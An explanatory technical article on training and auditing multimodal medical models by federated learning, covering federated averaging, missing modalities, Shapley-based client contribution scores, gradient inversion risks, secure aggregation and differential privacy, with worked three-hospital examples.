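# Interpreting and auditing multimodal models trained by federated learning

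## How one multimodal model is trained on data held by many parties

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own records. The parties send changes to the model or, in some arrangements, numbers that their own part of the model has computed from the records. The name comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, by McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016). They wanted to train models on the photographs and typed messages on people's phones without copying either to a data centre. Hospitals later adopted the method because privacy law often bars them from pooling patient data. A party that holds private data and takes part in training is called a client, and a server usually coordinates the clients.

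A multimodal model takes in more than one kind of input, or modality, such as images, text, audio or laboratory values. Interpreting such a model means explaining what its outputs depend on and whose data shaped it. Auditing it means checking its makers' claims about its training and behaviour. In a federation, usually nobody can examine the data, the training logs and the model together, as one team can in an ordinary project.

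Suppose three hospitals want a model that detects pneumonia. Hospital A has chest X-rays and the matching radiology reports for 200 patients. Hospital B has only X-rays, for 300 patients, and hospital C has only reports, for 500. No patient appears at two hospitals. *Multimodal Federated Learning With Missing Modalities through Feature Imputation Network* (2025) simulates a similar federation, with eight clients that each hold only images for 900 patients and two that each hold both images and reports for 1,116 patients.

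Medical federations mostly use simpler setups. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) reviewed 68 studies, and all 13 of the brain-cancer studies in its table used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) alone. Whether those 13 are single-modality depends on whether different MRI sequences count as separate modalities. *Med-MMFL* (Chhetri, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for multimodal medical federations, treats four MRI sequences of the same brain as four modalities, yet it criticises an earlier benchmark for splitting one heart recording into "modalities" by electrode group. A claim about how much a model relies on each modality therefore needs to list the modalities first.

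### One round of federated averaging

The algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed, federated averaging, runs in rounds. The server picks some or all of the clients and sends each of them the current parameters $w_t$, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Each chosen client $k$ trains this copy on its own records, often with several passes over them, and ends up with its own version $w_{t+1}^k$. It returns that version, or the difference from $w_t$, which is the client's update. The server then averages the versions, counting each client in proportion to its number of training examples $n_k$:

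$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{\sum_{j\in S_t}n_j}\;w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients in the round.

Suppose a parameter is 0.50 when the round begins. Local training moves it to 0.70 at hospital A, 0.40 at B and 0.60 at C. The hospitals' weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the new shared value is 0.14 + 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.56. If C had been offline, A and B would have had weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and the value would have been 0.52. A real system does this for millions of parameters at once and repeats it for many rounds.

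If every client takes part and makes just one training step on all its data, averaging their versions of the model gives exactly the model that one step on the pooled data would have produced. With more local steps, the versions drift apart and their average no longer matches the result of training on pooled data. McMahan and colleagues accepted this mismatch because the extra local steps cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments.

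Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks doesn't always work. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each network on its own 600 examples. The average of the two networks performed badly when they started from different random parameters, but had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone when they started from the same parameters. The server therefore begins every round by sending out one common model.

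### Encoders, the fusion module, and what stays at home

Most multimodal models have a separate encoder for each modality, which turns the raw input into a list of numbers, and a fusion module that combines the lists. In *Probabilistic Feature Imputation and Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Federated Aggregation* (2026), for example, an image network called ResNet-50 turns each X-ray into 256 numbers, and a language model called BERT does the same for each report. *BLOSSOM* (2026) distinguishes early fusion, which combines low-level features and needs every modality to be present, from late fusion, which first processes each modality separately and handles missing modalities better.

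There are many ways to build the fusion module, but little evidence for preferring one. In *OmniMed-FL*, Debnath, Saha and Misra (2026) trained eight versions in the same federation of five simulated hospitals. The versions' mean scores ranged from 0.636 to 0.759 on macro-F1, which weights each diagnosis equally and is 1 for a perfect classifier. But repeat runs of a single version could differ by more than that range, and Debnath and colleagues declined to rank the versions.

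Hospital C has no X-rays, so local training leaves its copy of the image encoder unchanged. Suppose one image-encoder parameter starts at 0.20, moves to 0.50 at A and 0.30 at B, and stays at 0.20 at C. The weighted average is 0.38 over A and B alone, but 0.29 over all three hospitals. Because C carries half the total weight, including its unchanged copy halves the parameter's change from 0.20.

*Multimodal Federated Learning under Dual-Axis Modality Missingness* (Orzikulova, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by averaging the model in blocks. For each encoder, the server includes only clients that hold the modality and weights them by the number of records that contain it. The server still averages the fusion module and the shared prediction layer over all participating clients. In the running example, hospital A gets a fifth of the weight in the fusion module, although only A has both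 a scan and a report for the same patient. Its 200 patients with both are the only matched pairs the model can learn from directly.

Some parts of the model may never leave the client. In the system of Orzikulova and colleagues, each client keeps a private prediction layer and adds its output to that of the shared layer when making a diagnosis. An auditor who received only the shared parameters would therefore examine a different predictor from the one in clinical use. By contrast, *Hybrid Federated Learning for Multimodal Fusion under Missing Modalities and Site Heterogeneity* (2026) fixes the features in advance and trains only the final decision layer jointly.

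Separate encoders for each modality are optional. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Systems*, contrast modality-specific encoders with unified ones, in which a single core processes every kind of input. Eklund (2026), in *Federated learning for unpaired multimodal data*, proposes a unified model for hospitals that each hold one modality. Each hospital would keep a small local adapter that converts its data into a common format, and all would train one shared transformer, the type of network behind current language models. In such a model, no block of the shared parameters is specific to images or to text, so the architecture does not show what role each modality plays.

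### Who holds what

The three hospitals hold data on different people, which makes this a horizontal federation. In a vertical federation, the parties hold different information about the same people. Shi and colleagues give the example of a hospital with patients' MRI scans and a biobank with the same patients' genomic data. In the usual vertical arrangement, which Peng, Bian and colleagues (2025) describe in *Multimodal Federated Learning*, each party runs its own encoder on its part of a patient's record and sends the resulting numbers to a server, which joins them and makes the prediction. The parties have to match their records patient by patient, which horizontal training doesn't require. In a hybrid federation, the parties differ in both the people they cover and the kinds of data they hold.

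Nearly all the research is on horizontal learning. The survey by Peng and colleagues lists 26 representative horizontal methods and three vertical ones. But the labels are not quite settled. Peng and colleagues treat hospitals with unequal sets of modalities as a hard case of horizontal learning. Shi and colleagues would put the case of hospitals B and C, which share neither patients nor a modality, in a separate category, federated transfer learning.

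A client may lack a modality entirely, or the modality may be missing only from some of its records, and Orzikulova and colleagues give each case its own notation. For client $k$ and modality $m$, $c_{k,m}$ is 1 if the client has any data in that modality and 0 if it doesn't. For a single record $i$, $a_{k,i,m}$ is 1 if the record includes the modality and 0 if it doesn't. Hospital C has no scans, so $c=0$ for scans, $a=0$ for scans in every record, and the hospital cannot train the image encoder. If hospital A loses one patient's scan, $a=0$ for that patient's scan, but $c$ is still 1 and A still trains the image encoder on its other 199 scans.

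A model can perform much worse when some clients lack entire modalities. Orzikulova and colleagues tested this on records from an Alzheimer's disease study with four modalities (MRI, genomic profiles, clinical assessments and biological samples), in which individual records already had gaps. Federated averaging scored 0.568 on macro-F1 when all clients held the same modalities. When the researchers removed modalities until every client had a different combination, its score fell to 0.330. Their own method fell from 0.568 to 0.395.

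Clients also differ in what their data contain. One hospital may see mostly pneumonia and another mostly healthy people. Data are independent and identically distributed, or IID, when every example is drawn separately from one common distribution. McMahan and colleagues call a federation non-IID when its clients' data do not look like random shares of one pool. A change to the model that lowers the error at one client may then raise it overall. Experimenters usually simulate this condition by randomly dividing a public dataset among clients. A parameter $\alpha$ controls the imbalance, and a smaller $\alpha$ makes each client's mix of diagnoses more lopsided.

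Two recent benchmarks disagree about how much it matters. In Debnath and colleagues' experiments, an uneven split of diagnoses across hospitals lowered macro-F1 by up to 0.27, while going from three hospitals to twenty lowered it by at most 0.10. Federated averaging still helped. With five hospitals at $\alpha=0.1$, it reached 0.662, compared with an average of 0.297 for models trained at one hospital alone. The clinical notes were synthetic and matched to X-rays by diagnosis, so these results are evidence about the learning system but little evidence about real patients.

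Chhetri and colleagues split real X-rays and their real reports among three simulated hospitals, and found that an uneven split made little difference. Federated averaging scored 83.0 on an even split and 84.1 on an uneven one ($\alpha=0.2$), on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Federation itself reduced accuracy, since a model trained on the pooled data scored 92.4. Their imbalance was milder, and their patients could have several findings at once, which probably blurred the split between hospitals. Such differences make accuracy in one simulated federation a poor guide to accuracy in another.

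### The Shapley value

To divide credit for a working model among the hospitals that trained it, researchers often use the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. *Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models* (Fan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the main ways to score contributions, along with the simpler leave-one-out method, which measures how much worse the result becomes without a given client.

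Let $N$ be a set of $n$ players and let $v(S)$ be the value that a group $S$ achieves by itself, for example the accuracy of a model trained on that group's data. Imagine the players joining one at a time. Each adds something to the group already there, and the amount depends on who came before. A player's Shapley value is the average of these additions over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

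The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before player $i$.

With two players there are only two orders. Suppose guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50, hospital A alone reaches 0.70, B alone reaches 0.60, and together they reach 0.84. A adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.24 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.22. B adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.14 if it comes second, so its value is 0.12. The two values sum to 0.34, which is the improvement over guessing. Leave-one-out would give 0.24 and 0.14, which sum to 0.38, more than the total improvement.

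Four axioms define the Shapley value. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total. Symmetry requires equal shares for two players who add the same amount to every group. The null-player axiom gives nothing to a player who never adds anything. Additivity requires that when two games are added together, say accuracy on men and accuracy on women, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of its shares in the two. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four.

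The Shapley value differs most from leave-one-out when data overlap. If A and B held identical records and reached 0.70 separately or together, leave-one-out would give both zero credit, because removing either would leave the score at 0.70, while the Shapley value would give each 0.10.

An exact calculation takes a lot of computation because it needs $v$ for every possible group. There are eight groups for three hospitals and more than a million for twenty, and each may require a separate training run. The result also depends entirely on the choice of $v$. Switching from accuracy on hospital A's patients to accuracy on hospital C's changes which hospital gets the most credit. The same formula can also divide credit among modalities instead of hospitals.

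### Four separate questions

Interpretability has a broad meaning in this field. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) define it in *Towards Interpretable Federated Learning* as one party's ability to explain its behaviour regarding models and data to the others in understandable terms. They note that clients want to know why they received a certain reward, developers want to know when the model fails, and regulators want to know whether the training complied with the rules. Peng and colleagues count interpretability among the open problems of multimodal federations and call for work on cross-modal attribution, per-modality influence and logging tools at the clients. These needs raise at least four questions, and a good answer to one can be useless for another.

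Client attribution assigns each client a share of responsibility for the model's quality or for a single output. The three hospitals would need it if they wanted to divide a joint grant according to how much each hospital's data improved pneumonia detection.

Modality influence is how much an output, or the model's accuracy, depends on one modality. For example, if a model predicts pneumonia, a radiologist may want to know whether the prediction depends on the X-ray or on a phrase in the report. Part of the effect may be a cross-modal interaction, which appears only when the model has both modalities.

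A party's contribution to the model is easily confused with the model's reliance on a modality. Suppose hospital B leaves the federation and accuracy barely drops, because hospital A's scans are enough to train the image encoder. B contributed little by the leave-one-out measure, yet the model may depend heavily on scans. The two questions have nearly the same answer only in a vertical federation where each party holds a single modality, because removing a party there also removes its modality.

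A process audit checks whether training followed the declared procedure. For example, Hospital C might suspect that the server gave the hospital's update a weight of 0.1 instead of the agreed 0.5. Under secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates, C cannot check this by asking to see the individual terms of the sum.

A behaviour audit checks what the finished model does and reveals. The auditor needs a probe set, which is data the auditor holds and is allowed to run through the model. For example, a regulator with a few hundred public pairs of X-rays and reports could test whether the model misses pneumonia more often in older patients, or how far its accuracy falls when the report is blank.

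A federation can pass the process audit and still produce a bad model. In the benchmark by Debnath and colleagues, the X-rays for each diagnosis came from whichever public collection had labels for that diagnosis, so an image's source partly predicts its diagnosis. Hospitals could follow every agreed step on such data and still train a model that recognises the collection instead of the disease. A probe set drawn from the same collections would also miss this fault.

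## What each party can and cannot see

The patients' records stay at the hospitals, but every update a hospital sends out is computed from those records and can reveal a lot about them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple case from Google's work on phone keyboards. A next-word prediction model usually has some parameters that change only when one particular word occurs in the training text. Anyone who sees which of these parameters changed can list the words that the user recently typed.

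### Rebuilding records from updates

Gradient inversion reconstructs training records from an update. It is named after the gradient, the list of parameter changes that a training step calculates from the data. In the most common form, the attacker guesses a record, calculates the update it would produce, and adjusts the guess until the result resembles the real update. Most studies assume an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives.

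The risk has already affected a project by two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital. In 2022 they wanted to train a federated model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) concluded in 2023 that each provider would be disclosing personal data to the other, because deliberate, "albeit cumbersome", attacks on the model could extract it. IMY added that other forms of federated learning might warrant a different conclusion. The project ended without an extension, according to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025).

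Attackers seem less able to reconstruct training images from updates than early demonstrations suggested. Valadi and colleagues gave the attacker very favourable conditions, with each update coming from a single image whose label the attacker knew. Only one of five modern image classifiers, tested at their usual resolution, leaked a partly recognisable picture, and training on two images at once turned that reconstruction almost to noise. But they tested only one target image per setting and excluded attackers who have a generative model of similar images. They also warn that many medical-imaging systems use small networks and low resolutions, like the setups they attacked successfully.

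Common training practices make the attack harder. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size (the number of records used in one training step) and of the image resolution. In *SoK*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved that reconstruction becomes harder as a client takes more local steps before sending its update, and found that attacks worked only early in training. However, *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that handle large batches or accumulate leakage over many rounds, so a test on one update can understate the risk of a whole training run.

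Text is more exposed than images. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed Wikipedia passages from the gradients of language models. For encoder-only models, which include BERT, the reconstructions scored 60% on a measure of word overlap with the original, even with 16 passages in a batch. For other language models, adding a little noise to the gradients left the score above 70%, though it had cut an earlier attack's score to almost zero. This result weakens Du and colleagues' judgement that the threat to language models is limited. In the three-hospital federation, the radiology reports may therefore need more protection than the X-rays.

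An attacker can also use what leaks from one modality to help reconstruct another. *MMGIA* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) first reconstructed an image and its text separately, then used a public model that matches images with captions to make the two reconstructions consistent. This worked better than attacking each modality alone. *Gradient Inversion of Multimodal Models* (Hemo, Zolfi and colleagues, 2025) recovered private document content from the gradients of models that answer questions about document images.

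A server that tampers with the model can do more damage than one that only watches. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) recovered exact rows of tabular data from large batches by choosing the parameters the server sent out. Their clients trained on the model without checking it and reported after a single step. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical check that clients can run on the parameters before training, which flagged even subtle changes in its tests. Hospitals that run such a check face a much smaller threat from tampering.

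### Secure aggregation with three hospitals

The server in federated averaging needs only the sum of the clients' updates. Secure aggregation lets it compute that sum without seeing any individual update. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, clients mask their updates with random numbers that cancel when the server adds the masked updates together.

In the earlier example, local training moved a parameter from 0.50 to 0.70 at hospital A, 0.40 at B and 0.60 at C. Multiplied by the hospitals' weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, these changes become +0.04, −0.03 and +0.05, which sum to 0.06.

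The protocol uses whole numbers that wrap around at a limit $R$, as the hours on a clock do. Let one unit stand for 0.01 and let $R=100$. The three updates become 4, −3 and 5, and −3 wraps around to 97. Each pair of hospitals then agrees on a secret random number from 0 to 99, called a mask. One hospital adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own. Suppose A and B agree on 37, A and C on 81, and B and C on 22.

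| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +37 + 81 | 122, which wraps to 22 |
| B | −3 | −37 + 22 | −18, which wraps to 82 |
| C | 5 | −81 − 22 | −98, which wraps to 2 |

The server adds 22, 82 and 2 to get 106, which wraps to 6, or 0.06. In general, client $i$ with update $x_i$ sends

$$y_i = x_i+\sum_{j>i}m_{ij}-\sum_{j<i}m_{ji} \pmod R,$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the mask that clients $i$ and $j$ share. Every mask enters the total once with a plus and once with a minus, so $\sum_i y_i=\sum_i x_i$.

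The three messages fit other updates equally well. Suppose A had lowered the parameter to 0.40, B had raised it to 0.70 and C had raised it to 0.54. The weighted changes would have been −2, 6 and 2, which also sum to 6. With masks of 10 for A and B, 14 for A and C, and 86 for B and C, the hospitals would still have sent 22, 82 and 2. All masks are equally likely, so the server cannot tell whether A pushed the parameter up and B pushed it down, or the reverse.

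The same holds for any number of clients, because adding some amount to one client's update and subtracting it from another's leaves the sum unchanged. With three hospitals and a million parameters, the server receives a million sums, which leaves two million numbers undetermined that no analysis of the sums can recover.

A real protocol also has to handle dropouts. If hospital C disconnects before it sends its number, the messages from A and B add up to 4 after wrapping. Their true sum is 1, and the other 3 is left over from the masks they share with C. The hospitals therefore exchange encrypted pieces of their secrets in advance, so that those still connected can help the server reconstruct C's masks and subtract them. But if C's message is only late, a server that has reconstructed C's masks could read C's update when it arrives. Each hospital therefore adds a second, private mask, and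 the others help the server remove either a hospital's shared masks or its private one, but never both.

In the original design, every pair of clients needs a mask, so the server's work grows with the square of the number of clients, $N$. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version in which each client shares masks with only a few others, so the work grows roughly as $N\log N$. The difference hardly matters when only a handful of hospitals take part.

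Secure aggregation has weaknesses that better masks cannot fix. With only two clients, each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's. The Swedish project had two providers, so secure aggregation would not have hidden their updates from each other.

A multimodal federation can have the same problem with more clients. Hospital C cannot train the image encoder, so the sum for that encoder contains only A's and B's updates, and A can subtract its own to get B's exactly. How well the sum hides a client's encoder updates therefore depends on how many clients hold that modality, not on the size of the federation.

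Repeated rounds can also expose individual clients. If the three hospitals train together in one round and C sits out the next, the difference between the two sums gives only a rough indication of C's update, because updates vary from round to round. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) combined many rounds with changing participants to infer which clients held a particular record. The server only observed, so the clients could not have detected the attack. In *MedLeak* (Shi, Haque and colleagues, 2024), an actively malicious server recovered medical data from aggregated updates by crafting the model that the clients trained.

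### What added noise removes

Secure aggregation hides whose update is whose, but the exact sum, and the model built from it, can still reveal facts about the training data. Differential privacy limits this. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in the data of one person, or of one whole client. A random procedure $\mathcal A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

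$$\Pr[\mathcal A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal A(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, the result is almost equally likely with or without that person's data. In federated training, the usual way to get this property is to cap the size of each contribution and then add random noise in proportion to the cap.

The meaning of "private" depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google launched more than thirty keyboard language models with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69 and $\delta=10^{-10}$. Ignoring $\delta$, one user's data can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely at the lower end of that range. At the upper end, the factor is about 880,000, so the formal guarantee alone rules out very little, although actual leakage may be far smaller than this worst-case bound.

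In those keyboard models, the server added the noise, so users had to trust it to do so. Alternatively, each client can add a little noise before secure aggregation, so that the server receives only a noisy sum. Google did this for a feature that selects text on Android phones. Daly and colleagues say that the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee, and that only empirical tests provided evidence of anonymity.

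Noise reduces accuracy much more in a federation of a few hospitals than in one of thousands of phones. Suppose that protecting one client requires adding noise with a standard deviation of 5 units to the sum. The three hospitals' sum was 6, so the noise would be nearly as large as the signal. If 3,000 phones contribute 2 units each, the sum is 6,000 and the same noise barely matters. According to *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024), hospital federations typically have five to ten clients, and Kerkouche and colleagues note that such small groups usually cannot tolerate the loss of accuracy.

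Noise strong enough to hide one patient also tends to hide patterns that only a few patients show, such as a rare phrase in the radiology reports. Noise that protects a whole hospital limits how much the model can depend on whether that hospital took part. Client attribution is meant to measure that dependence, so a federation can't give each client both strong privacy and precise credit using the same released model.

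Any calculation that uses only the released model, including an explanation of it, keeps the original privacy guarantee, so an auditor can run a thousand tests on the model without weakening that guarantee. But if hospital A computes an explanation on its own patients' data and publishes it, the explanation releases new information and needs its own protection.

### Which combinations of clients anyone can evaluate

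The Shapley value needs a score for every group of clients, or coalition. To see how many of these scores secure aggregation leaves within reach, consider one round in which every client takes part. Let $M_0$ be the model before the round, $M$ the model after it, and $U_i$ client $i$'s update, already multiplied by its weight. Then

$$M=M_0+\sum_{i=1}^{N}U_i .$$

The server knows $M_0$ and $M$, which correspond to the empty coalition and the coalition of all clients. Client $i$ receives both models and also knows its own update, $U_i$. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) points out that the client can therefore also form $M_0+U_i$, which contains only its own update, and $M-U_i$, which contains everyone else's.

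Client $i$ can't work out the model of a coalition that contains some, but not all, of the other clients. Adding $d$ to the update of another client inside the coalition and subtracting $d$ from the update of another client outside it changes the coalition's model by $d$, but leaves the total and everything client $i$ can see the same.

With three hospitals, leaving out one leaves a pair, so together the hospitals can form all eight coalitions. But each hospital can form only four, and A cannot build a model from its own update and B's. With four hospitals there are 16 coalitions, and nobody can form any of the six pairs. For any $N$ of three or more, the clients can together form $2N+2$ of the $2^N$ coalitions. With ten hospitals, this is 22 out of 1,024. A hospital could show its update to another, but it would then lose the protection it had.

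In the running example, hospital C can form $M_0+U_C=0.55$ to represent its own model and $M-U_C=0.51$ to represent a round without it. However, C's local model actually has the value 0.60, and a round without C would have given 0.52. C can correct for these differences by rescaling if it knows the weights. It can't correct for earlier rounds, because $M_0$ is treated as the empty coalition even though, after the first round, it already contains every hospital's earlier contributions. Both problems affect contribution scores computed from $M_0$, $M_0+U_C$, $M-U_C$ and $M$.

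### Four regimes compared

The fourth regime uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps data secret from the machine's operator and can prove which code it runs. Clients send it encrypted updates, and only the results that the code releases come out. Daly and colleagues present this as a direction for future systems because current ones give outsiders few ways to check what the server does.

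The table assumes that clients receive the shared model after every round and, in the noise regime, add the noise themselves before secure aggregation. "Sums" means the total of the updates in a round, and "probe outputs" means the finished model's outputs on data the party supplies.

| Regime | Party | Records | Single updates | Sums | Final model | Probe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain updates | Server | no, but may reconstruct some | all | yes | yes | yes |
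| | Client | own | own | yes | yes | yes |
| | Outside auditor | no | only if the server shares logs | only if given each round's model | if given | yes, with query access |
| Secure aggregation | Server | no | none | yes | yes | yes |
| | Client | own | own | yes | yes | yes |
| | Outside auditor | no | none | only if given each round's model | if given | yes, with query access |
| Added noise | Server | no | none | noisy | noisy | yes, from the noisy model |
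| | Client | own | own | noisy | noisy | yes, from the noisy model |
| | Outside auditor | no | none | noisy, if given each round's model | noisy, if given | yes, with query access |
| Trusted hardware | Server | no | none | only if the code releases them | if released | yes, with query access |
| | Client | own | own | yes, from successive models | yes | yes |
| | Outside auditor | no | none | only if the code releases them | if given | yes, with query access |

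The last column hardly changes across regimes, so an explanation that needs only the finished model and a probe set still works under every form of protection in the table. For example, a regulator can test the model with blank reports whether or not the hospitals masked their updates. If noise was added, the test describes the noisy model, which is also the model doctors would use.

Explanations that need records from training mostly fail. Suppose the model has learned to treat a harmless phrase in a report as a sign of pneumonia. The auditor can find this fault with a probe set, but tracing it to hospital A or C requires their reports or their separate updates, and the server never receives either under secure aggregation. A hospital can still examine its own records and report what it finds, but the others have to trust that report without checking it.

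Trusted hardware could reduce this loss. Code inside the protected area can handle each update separately, so it could evaluate any coalition and release only the resulting scores. The federation would have to decide on this evaluation before training starts, because the code cannot analyse updates it has already deleted. The scores would also reveal something about each hospital.

Even the tests that are still possible require suitable data. A probe set for the pneumonia model must include patients with both an X-ray and a report. Hospital A has 200 such patients but cannot share their records. An auditor who uses public pairs of X-rays and reports learns how the model behaves on those patients, who may differ from the patients at the three hospitals.

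## Which client shaped the model

Asking which hospital shaped the pneumonia model can mean several things. The hospitals may want to know how much each one raised the model's accuracy, to divide a grant. A doctor who sees a wrong diagnosis may want to know which hospital's training produced it. A publisher of case reports may want to know which hospital trained on its reports without a licence.

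Each question has its own methods, which need different kinds of access. Some accuracy scores work under secure aggregation. The methods for single outputs need every client's model in plain form. The main method for detecting dataset use works under secure aggregation but gives the server enough information to undo the protection.

### Scoring contributions to accuracy

Under secure aggregation, a client can form four models: the shared model before a round ($M_0$), the shared model after it ($M$), the model with only the client's own update ($M_0+U_i$), and the model with only everyone else's ($M-U_i$). Jaramillo Velez and colleagues compare three scores that need only these models and a function $v$, such as accuracy on a test set that every client holds. In the examples below, $v$ is the gain in accuracy over $M_0$, so $v(M_0)=0$.

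Leave-One-Out is the loss from removing one client:

$$\mathrm{LOO}(i)=v(M)-v(M-U_i)$$

Fair-Private, which Jaramillo Velez and colleagues introduce, averages this loss with the gain from adding the client to the starting model. It then rescales the results so that they sum to $v(M)$:

$$\alpha(i)=\tfrac12\Bigl(\mathrm{LOO}(i)+v(M_0+U_i)-v(M_0)\Bigr),\qquad \mathrm{FP}(i)=\frac{\alpha(i)}{\sum_{k}\alpha(k)}\,v(M)$$

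Fair-Private satisfies three of the four Shapley axioms: efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom. The rescaling breaks the fourth, additivity. According to Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, no score built from the visible coalitions can be both additive and efficient. They keep efficiency because a federation usually has a fixed budget to divide.

In both scores, each client tests its own update and reports the result, so it can lie. Everybody-Else, their second proposal, tries to prevent this by scoring client $i$ only from the reports of the other clients:

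$$e(i)=\frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{[v(M)-v(M_0+U_j)]+[v(M-U_j)-v(M_0)]}{2},\qquad \mathrm{EE}(i)=\frac{e(i)}{\sum_{k}e(k)}\,v(M)$$

Each term describes what the federation achieved beyond client $j$. Client $i$ is included in every term, while each other client is left out of one, so the sum gives more weight to client $i$.

The table covers two cases. In the first, discussed earlier, two clients have identical data, and either alone achieves the full gain of 0.2. In the second, three clients add 0.10, 0.05 and nothing, independently of one another. The last three rows repeat the second case, except that client 3 falsely reports that its update alone achieves 0.15 and that the model without it achieves 0.

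| Case | Client | Shapley value | Leave-One-Out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| | 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Additive | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0625 |
| | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0375 |
| Additive, client 3 lies | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| | 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

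Fair-Private corrects Leave-One-Out's failure on duplicates. Everybody-Else gives a quarter of the total to a client that added nothing, which violates the null-player axiom. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues accept this violation because a free rider can send random numbers anyway, instead of a visibly zero update.

A client can still raise its own score by lying. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues prove that a client's reports never enter its own $e(i)$, but they warn that a client can lower the scores of others. In a test with six clients, each one controlled between 13% and 31% of another's unscaled score. The final score divides by the sum of everyone's $e$, so lowering the others' scores raises the liar's share. In the table, the lie doubles client 3's score from 0.0375 to 0.075, which is what the same lie would produce under Fair-Private.

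A little algebra explains the match. With $G=v(M)-v(M_0)$, each term in the sum for $e(i)$ equals $G-\alpha(j)$, so

$$e(i)-e(k)=\frac{\alpha(i)-\alpha(k)}{(N-1)^2}.$$

Everybody-Else therefore ranks clients in the same order as Fair-Private whenever the totals are positive, and a client that inflates its own $\alpha$ still moves up the ranking. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with a median or screening for unusual reports. With either change, the two methods would no longer always rank clients in the same order.

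The division by $(N-1)^2$ also pushes the scores closer together. If one of ten clients produced the entire gain, Everybody-Else would award that client 11.1% of the total and each of the others 9.9%. The order is right, but a grant divided this way would be split almost equally.

### How well the scores match the Shapley value

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues tested the scores on three medical image datasets and on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, with the data split unevenly among nine simulated clients. They compared the resulting client rankings with those from a multi-round Shapley value, which evaluates every combination of updates in every round and requires access to the updates in plain form. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was between 0.89 and 0.95 for the two new scores and between 0.55 and 0.82 for Leave-One-Out. Against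 the exact Shapley value, which requires training a separate model for every combination of clients, it was between 0.83 and 0.98 for the new scores and between 0.48 and 0.75 for Leave-One-Out.

These are good results for scores computed in a single round from only 20 of the 512 possible coalitions. The correlations fell to between 0.84 and 0.87 as the federation grew to 15 clients. They were also lower early in training and when the clients had more similar data, which makes them hard to rank.

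The results are less useful for deciding how to divide money. Before comparing the sizes of the scores, Jaramillo Velez and colleagues subtracted the lowest score from all of them and divided by the mean. This removes the floor that Everybody-Else gives every client, so payments based on the unadjusted scores could be far from the Shapley value even when the error on their measure is small.

The scores were more clearly useful for finding bad data. When one of nine clients trained on false labels, Fair-Private and Everybody-Else gave that client the lowest score more often than Leave-One-Out did, and nearly as often as the multi-round Shapley value.

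### Why a client's score can change

A client's contribution score depends on both its data and the rule that combines the clients' updates. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) replaced federated averaging with four other rules. FedProx discourages local models from drifting far from the shared one, and FedNova adjusts for how much local training each client did. Krum and Zeno are meant to withstand malicious clients. Changing the rule substantially altered the scores under several scoring methods.

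In each round, Krum selects the one client whose version of the model is closest to its neighbours' and makes that version the new shared model. The other clients' training from that round is discarded, however good their data. A hospital with unusual patients would often be passed over, because its version tends to be far from the others.

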